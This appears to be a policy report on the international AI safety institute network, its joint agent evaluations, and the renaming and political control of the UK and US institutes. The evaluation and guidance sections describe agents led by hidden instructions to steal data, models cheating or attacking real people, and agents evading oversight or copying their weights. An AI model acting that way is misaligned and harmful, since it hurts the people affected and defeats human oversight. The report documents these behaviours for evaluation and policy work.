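The members moved on to AI agents in their third exercise, in July 2025. Britain led a part on cyberattacks and Singapore one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore's part worked. Two unnamed models, a larger closed one and a smaller open one, each received 156 tasks in each of nine languages, along with simulated tools for jobs such as reading files or sending money. Some tasks were plainly criminal. In others the request was innocent, but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction to steal data. A third group tested carelessness, for example by asking the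 agent to post a batch of tweets, one of which included a password.

The larger model passed 46% of the tasks on average and the smaller one 23%. These figures are far below those of the second exercise, but they don't measure safety alone. An agent failed if it carried out a fraud or refused a harmless task, and in the third group it could also fail because it couldn't work the tools. About 30% of the harmless tasks in English went wrong in execution. A more capable agent might therefore score better without being more careful, or do more damage because its frauds succeed.

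Some agents also noticed that the setting was artificial. One was told to invent an identity and apply for a US social security number, and it did so but added a note about using such simulations responsibly. This makes the results harder to interpret, because the same agent might have refused if it had believed the application was real.

The most useful results concern testing methods. Laboratories often use one model to grade another because human grading is slow and expensive. In these tests, one judge model disagreed with human checkers in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23% to 41%. Both were usually more lenient than the humans. In one task, an agent had to move money out of stolen accounts, and the judges classed the request as harmless. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. An evaluator who relied on an automated judge in those languages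 would probably overestimate how safe an agent was.

Adan and colleagues found no later joint exercise published by October 2026. The United States had already become less involved. It helped lead the pilot, gave only some input on cybersecurity in the second exercise, and took no part in the third.

### Written guidance

After San Diego, the Network concentrated on writing down good practice. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out the eight points of agreement and five open questions that the Network published in February 2026. The members agreed, for instance, that evaluators should decide what they are measuring before they start, report enough for others to repeat the work, and state how uncertain the results are. They had not settled how much to disclose about dangerous capabilities, or how to test a whole AI system, including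 its tools and filters, rather than just the model.

The first full guidance followed in July, when the members met in Seoul. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is for outside evaluators who want to run existing automated tests. It advises them to check whether a test has become too easy to separate the best models, and whether a model may have seen the questions in training. It also recommends trying different prompts before concluding that a model can't do something, and comparing automated grades with human ones on a sample of answers, which the joint exercises had shown to be necessary.

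The guidance leaves out most of the methods that matter for the most dangerous capabilities. It doesn't cover red-teaming, human uplift studies or tests of how a model tends to behave, and for agents it mostly refers readers to other publications. It also excludes the interpretation of results, although the founders had named shared approaches to interpreting tests as an example of the guidance they hoped to produce. Interpretation is harder to agree on because it comes close to judging which models are too risky to release, which governments disagree about.

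Members have published separate papers on some of the open questions, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Singapore wrote about testing whole systems. France advised evaluators with little money to start with quick tests and to ask what decision the results will inform. The Canadian institute argued for as much openness as possible, except about things like biological test questions and working jailbreaks. The Network has said it will turn to agents next.

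### What members can share

The British and American institutes have tested unreleased models since 2024, while the other members of the network mostly have to wait until a model is released. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, asked how much the two institutes should share with the other members. For each kind of information, she considered whether it contains company secrets and whether a leak would help someone misuse AI or catch up with the leading developers.

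She sorted the answers into three tiers:

- The British and American institutes should share low-risk material by default. This includes evaluation standards, testing software such as Inspect, definitions of an AI incident and lessons about how to build an institute.
- They should decide case by case on test results for released models, unfinished research, forecasts of future capabilities and detailed testing methods. A full account of how testers drew out a dangerous ability could also serve as instructions for an attacker.
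- They should keep back test results and access for unreleased models, reports of security breaches at AI companies, and secrets such as model weights. They might still share some of this with a trusted ally.

Thurnherr saw benefits in sharing. Common standards would spare companies from conflicting demands and give them less reason to move to the country with the weakest rules, and more institutes could contribute to the research. The main danger is that companies would stop cooperating if their secrets spread. She also warned that institutes that share everything may all adopt the same flawed methods.

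Almost everything the Network has published falls into her first tier or the safer end of the second. The joint tests used models that members could obtain without special access, and the guidance covers public benchmarks. Starting there is sensible, but it means the Network does little to warn its members about a dangerous model before release. Even the exchange between close allies has proved fragile. In September 2026, the White House asked American companies to withhold new models from UK AISI.

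The AI Office is a regulator that can fine developers, so a developer that voluntarily shows its weaknesses to an institute may not want the findings to reach the Office. The European Union could use its powers to get information for itself, but sharing company secrets with nine other governments would raise the objections Thurnherr describes.

Japan wants more than benchmarks. *Japan to Enhance Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (Jiji Press, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the government proposed working more closely with foreign agencies and AI developers, with cyberattacks by models such as Claude Mythos in mind. The Japanese and Korean institutes held their first joint technical workshop, with 30 people, on 8 and 9 October (Akinai, 2026, *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合*). Two countries can probably cooperate more closely than the full group, since leaks are easier to trace and neither side has to satisfy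 eight others.

Adan and colleagues are more concerned with who controls the work that members do share. In every exercise, the lead institutes also ran the models and built the scoring tools. Kenya went from checking Kiswahili answers to writing ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran those tasks and scored them by its own rules. Kenya has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but no dedicated computing power on the public record. No Indian institution supported the work in Hindi and Telugu, two of the languages in which the automated judges were least reliable.

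Poverty can't fully explain this pattern, because Canada has no recorded model runs either. It is unclear from the documents whether Canada and Kenya wanted a larger role. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of an exercise. Exercises run this way would be slower and perhaps less consistent, but there is little reason to refuse on security grounds. Letting Kenya run its own fraud tasks on an open-weight model would reveal no secrets, and it would give the Network another member able to repeat a test and catch a mistake.

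## Why did "safety" leave the names, and did the work change?

UK AISI dropped its work on bias when it changed its name in February 2025, but it kept testing for the most serious dangers and expanded its work on crime. The American body changed more. In June 2025 it was also given the job of assessing foreign models and opposing foreign regulation, and in 2026 it lost two directors and some of its freedom to publish.

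### From safety to security in Britain

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the British institute's renaming on 14 February 2025 at the Munich Security Conference. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name reflected a focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Kyle promised that the institute's work "won't change", but the same announcement ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech and created a team to study criminal misuse.

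Ten days later Kyle (2025) explained the change in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee. He wrote that it matched what the public expected of such a body, and that his department would deal with bias through other programmes, such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways to reduce discrimination by AI systems.

Kyle used "security" mostly to mean protecting the country from people who use AI to do harm, whereas the founding paper of 2023 had used it to mean protecting AI systems themselves. In his letter, he also cited the international report chaired by Yoshua Bengio and warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" and that the government must not ignore them. Loss of control therefore stayed within the remit, although the press release did not mention it.

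### Two new names in Washington

Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, turned US AISI into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 3 June 2025. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. He gave no example from the institute's work. US AISI couldn't regulate anyone, so his complaint fits the wider politics of AI safety better than it fits the institute's record.

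The second American renaming had little to do with safety. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order to replace the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). "Super intelligence", or SI, became the preferred term in federal documents and communications (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). AI researchers normally reserve that term for systems far more capable than people, but the government now uses it for AI in general.

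Dickey points out in *AI by any other name?* that the order left existing legal definitions alone for the time being. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a new definition. By mid-October CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

### The summits changed their names too

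The international summits had already started dropping "safety" from their names. Britain called the Bletchley Park meeting the AI Safety Summit, but France held an AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, and India held an AI Impact Summit a year later. Each host chose a name that suited its priorities. France wanted to attract investment as well as discuss risk, and India wanted to show what AI could do for developing countries.

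Britain and the United States refused to sign the Paris declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, which about 60 other countries and organisations supported. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned in his speech against excessive regulation and said he had come to talk about opportunity rather than safety. Kyle announced the new British name three days later.

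### The remits compared

The table sets the remits announced in 2025 against what the two institutes had done before.

| Subject | UK AISI from February 2025 | US body from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons | Kept | Kept, as examples of "demonstrable risks" |
| Bias | Dropped, with other programmes responsible | Not listed |
| Freedom of speech | Expressly excluded | Not listed, though Lutnick criticised "censorship" |
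| Fraud, child sexual abuse and other crime | New team with the Home Office | Not listed |
| Loss of control | Kept, according to Kyle's letter | Not listed |
| Foreign models | Tests of models from anywhere, open or closed | Added: capabilities, hidden backdoors and foreign influence |
| Foreign regulation | No role | Added: guard against "burdensome and unnecessary" rules |
| Standards | Mainly the job of other bodies | Kept as voluntary, with US dominance as an aim |
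| Access to companies' models | Voluntary | Voluntary |

The second American renaming barely changed the remit. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats Lutnick's list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". Otherwise, it only omits two references to NIST's Information Technology Laboratory.

### Did Britain narrow the work or relabel it?

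Kyle was mostly right that the testing would not change. Ian Hogarth, still the institute's chair, said its focus had been on security from the start, and its later work on cyberattacks and safeguards continued what it had done in 2024. The institute also did more work on loss of control. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, an international fund that began with £15 million for research on making AI systems behave as people intend. In 2026 it tested whether models would cheat or carry out unsanctioned attacks, which a body concerned only with criminals and hostile states would have had less reason to study.

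The institute's remit narrowed, but this affected a fairly small part of its work. Its 2024 experiment on biased career advice would not fit the new remit. Other government programmes can study such questions, but they probably can't examine a model before its release. Research on wider social effects continued. For example, the 2026 partnership with Microsoft included society's resilience to AI.

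American politics may explain the new wording better than it explains the institute's choice of work. The timing is suggestive, and so is the promise to avoid freedom of speech, which had never been a prominent subject at the institute. The promise makes most sense as reassurance to people who associated AI safety with censorship. This evidence is circumstantial, and Kyle gave other reasons. If he did hope to please Washington, the new name did not stop the White House from asking American companies in September 2026 to withhold new models from UK AISI.

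The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the AI industry, saw a turn towards defence. Khlaaf (2025), its chief AI scientist, pointed to UK AISI's partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence. She argued that frontier models are a security risk in military use because attackers can exploit their weaknesses and extract sensitive training data. She feared that superficial tests "under the banner of security" would be used to approve such systems before they were ready, and she wanted evaluators to be insulated from industry partnerships.

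She had reason to worry about industry. On the day of the renaming, the British government also announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using its models in public services, so the department that promoted Anthropic's products was also responsible for testing them. UK AISI's reports since then have described serious misconduct by Anthropic's models. But those reports cover general-purpose models and don't show how carefully anyone checks the versions that armed forces use.

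After the renaming, the institute stayed in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology rather than moving into the defence ministry or an intelligence agency. Kyle wrote in his letter that he had "instructed" it to take a leading role in testing models from any source, which shows that the department's minister could direct it. It works with the defence laboratory, the Home Office and the National Cyber Security Centre as partners.

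### The American work continued, with a different purpose

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that campaigns on technology policy, welcomed the first American renaming. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes the group's president, Brad Carson, who called the change a continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name". Carson thought the administration had accepted that innovation and security belonged together. He added that lawmakers still had to give CAISI enough resources and authority.

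The Miami Herald reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that CAISI had kept evaluating models, although people had expected it to turn from safety to speeding up AI. CAISI had also renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to match the administration's priorities.

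The American body even returned to loss of control, which is missing from its official list of tasks. In October 2026 it published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) with the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. The guidance sets out ten voluntary practices to help companies that train or test AI agents deal with "SI control incidents". In these incidents, an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits or weaken human oversight. The guidance is not mainly about attackers tricking an agent with a hidden instruction, because in that case someone told the agent what to do.

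The guidance advises developers to tell agents exactly what is out of bounds, restrict their network access to an approved list where possible, and be able to stop them quickly. UK AISI had lacked these protections in July, when agents in one of its tests acted against real people. Developers are also advised to watch for ways an agent could run a model without supervision or copy its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and to expect agents to find and exploit weak points often. The American government was still working on AI safety in the sense used at the Bletchley summit.

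The American institute's purpose had still changed. It was originally meant to make advanced AI safer, and its successor, CAISI, also has to report on competition with China and defend American companies against foreign rules. CAISI can do both honestly, but the new duties give it a reason to study the faults of Chinese models more openly than those of American ones. Defence and intelligence agencies are also more visible in the American work than in the British, since the NSA helped write the October guidance and some of CAISI's tests are classified.

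### Three leaders in four months

CAISI lost two directors in 2026. In April the administration appointed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, and Axios reported that it pushed him out after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, who had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science, resigned in July after three months. Quartz (2026) reported that the Commerce Department gave no reason and promised to name a new director within weeks.

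According to Johnson's *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months*, Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST only in June, took over as acting head. The post was still without a permanent head in November, when the Associated Press (AP) examined the centre in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), published by ABC News.

The centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to AP. US AISI started with the same amount, but the centre now has agreements with at least five leading developers, up from two. OpenAI, whose models it tests, has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

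### What did the centre stop publishing?

In June 2026 administration officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out Executive Order 14409. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, names the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, as one of these officials. They acted amid concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. CAISI was to continue its tests internally.

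Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected on 26 June in a letter to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He asked them to allow publication as far as possible, arguing that open results help American researchers and warn businesses about unsafe Chinese models. AP dates questions from Congress to August, but at least one member had raised the issue earlier.

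On 17 July NIST released CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a 21-page study of a Chinese open-weight model, so AP's statement that the centre "has stopped publishing its research" is too broad. CAISI judged the model probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from six months earlier. NIST (2026) added that the model seemed to resist jailbreaks better than other Chinese open models, but that anyone who runs such a model on their own machines can bypass its safeguards.

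NIST also lists an assessment of the next version, GLM-5.3, and the joint British and American study of Kimi K3. In NIST's published results, Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 and scored 32% on ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can get in turning a software flaw into a working attack. The guidance on control incidents followed in October. On 24 November, after AP's story, the centre released NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft for public comment on measuring how much AI helps people do a task.

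The halt most likely applies to tests of American companies' models, particularly before release. From 2025 onwards, the assessments of named models on NIST's list are of Chinese models, with American ones included mainly for comparison. CAISI had published only a handful of its 40 or more evaluations, so the halt may have changed less than the headlines suggested.

Officials have good reason to keep some testing methods secret, but not to withhold every result. UK AISI reported GPT-6.2 Astra's attacks on the institute's hardest range in some detail without giving instructions for repeating them. Under the American arrangement, the public can read more about the weaknesses of a Chinese model than about those of the American models that most American businesses use.

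### Closer to the White House

On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information, a technology news site, that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited the two men to help manage the centre. Two former officials then told AP that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Formally, CAISSI remained part of the Commerce Department.

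The main argument for the arrangement is that the centre's findings should reach the people who make decisions about AI. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring CAISSI's leaders closer. The White House was taking on more of this work anyway. In early October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026) and put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of coordinating AI policy. Supporters told AP that the centre could gain prominence and perhaps money.

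Critics fear that political staff could alter or suppress findings to help technology companies. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, told AP that she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would do the centre's work. The centre already answered to a cabinet member who could change its name and purpose with a press statement, so it was never fully independent. But Cairncross had helped stop it from publishing, and his office made the September request to keep new models from the British. Giving him more control over the testers increases the risk that the public hears only results that suit the administration.

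There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a finding, but so few American results have been published that outsiders would have trouble noticing if someone had.

### A legal basis in Congress

A Senate bill would make the centre harder to abolish. Two Republicans and two Democrats introduced the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) on 26 February, and it went to the commerce committee. It would require NIST to set up a Center for Artificial Intelligence Standards and Innovation within 90 days of becoming law. The centre's mission would be to help companies and agencies develop voluntary ways of assessing AI.

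The bill would give a small centre a broad range of tasks. The centre would support red-teaming, study how to prevent the use of AI for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, develop ways to detect AI-generated content, and work with allies on standards. It would also list occupations that need more training.

Under the bill, the centre could assess systems only with public information or information that companies volunteer, so it would have no right to examine unreleased models. The centre's listed functions include publishing tools and guidance but not test results, so the bill would not clearly have prevented the halt in June. The bill would also write into law a name the administration has since abandoned. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current term ends in January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.
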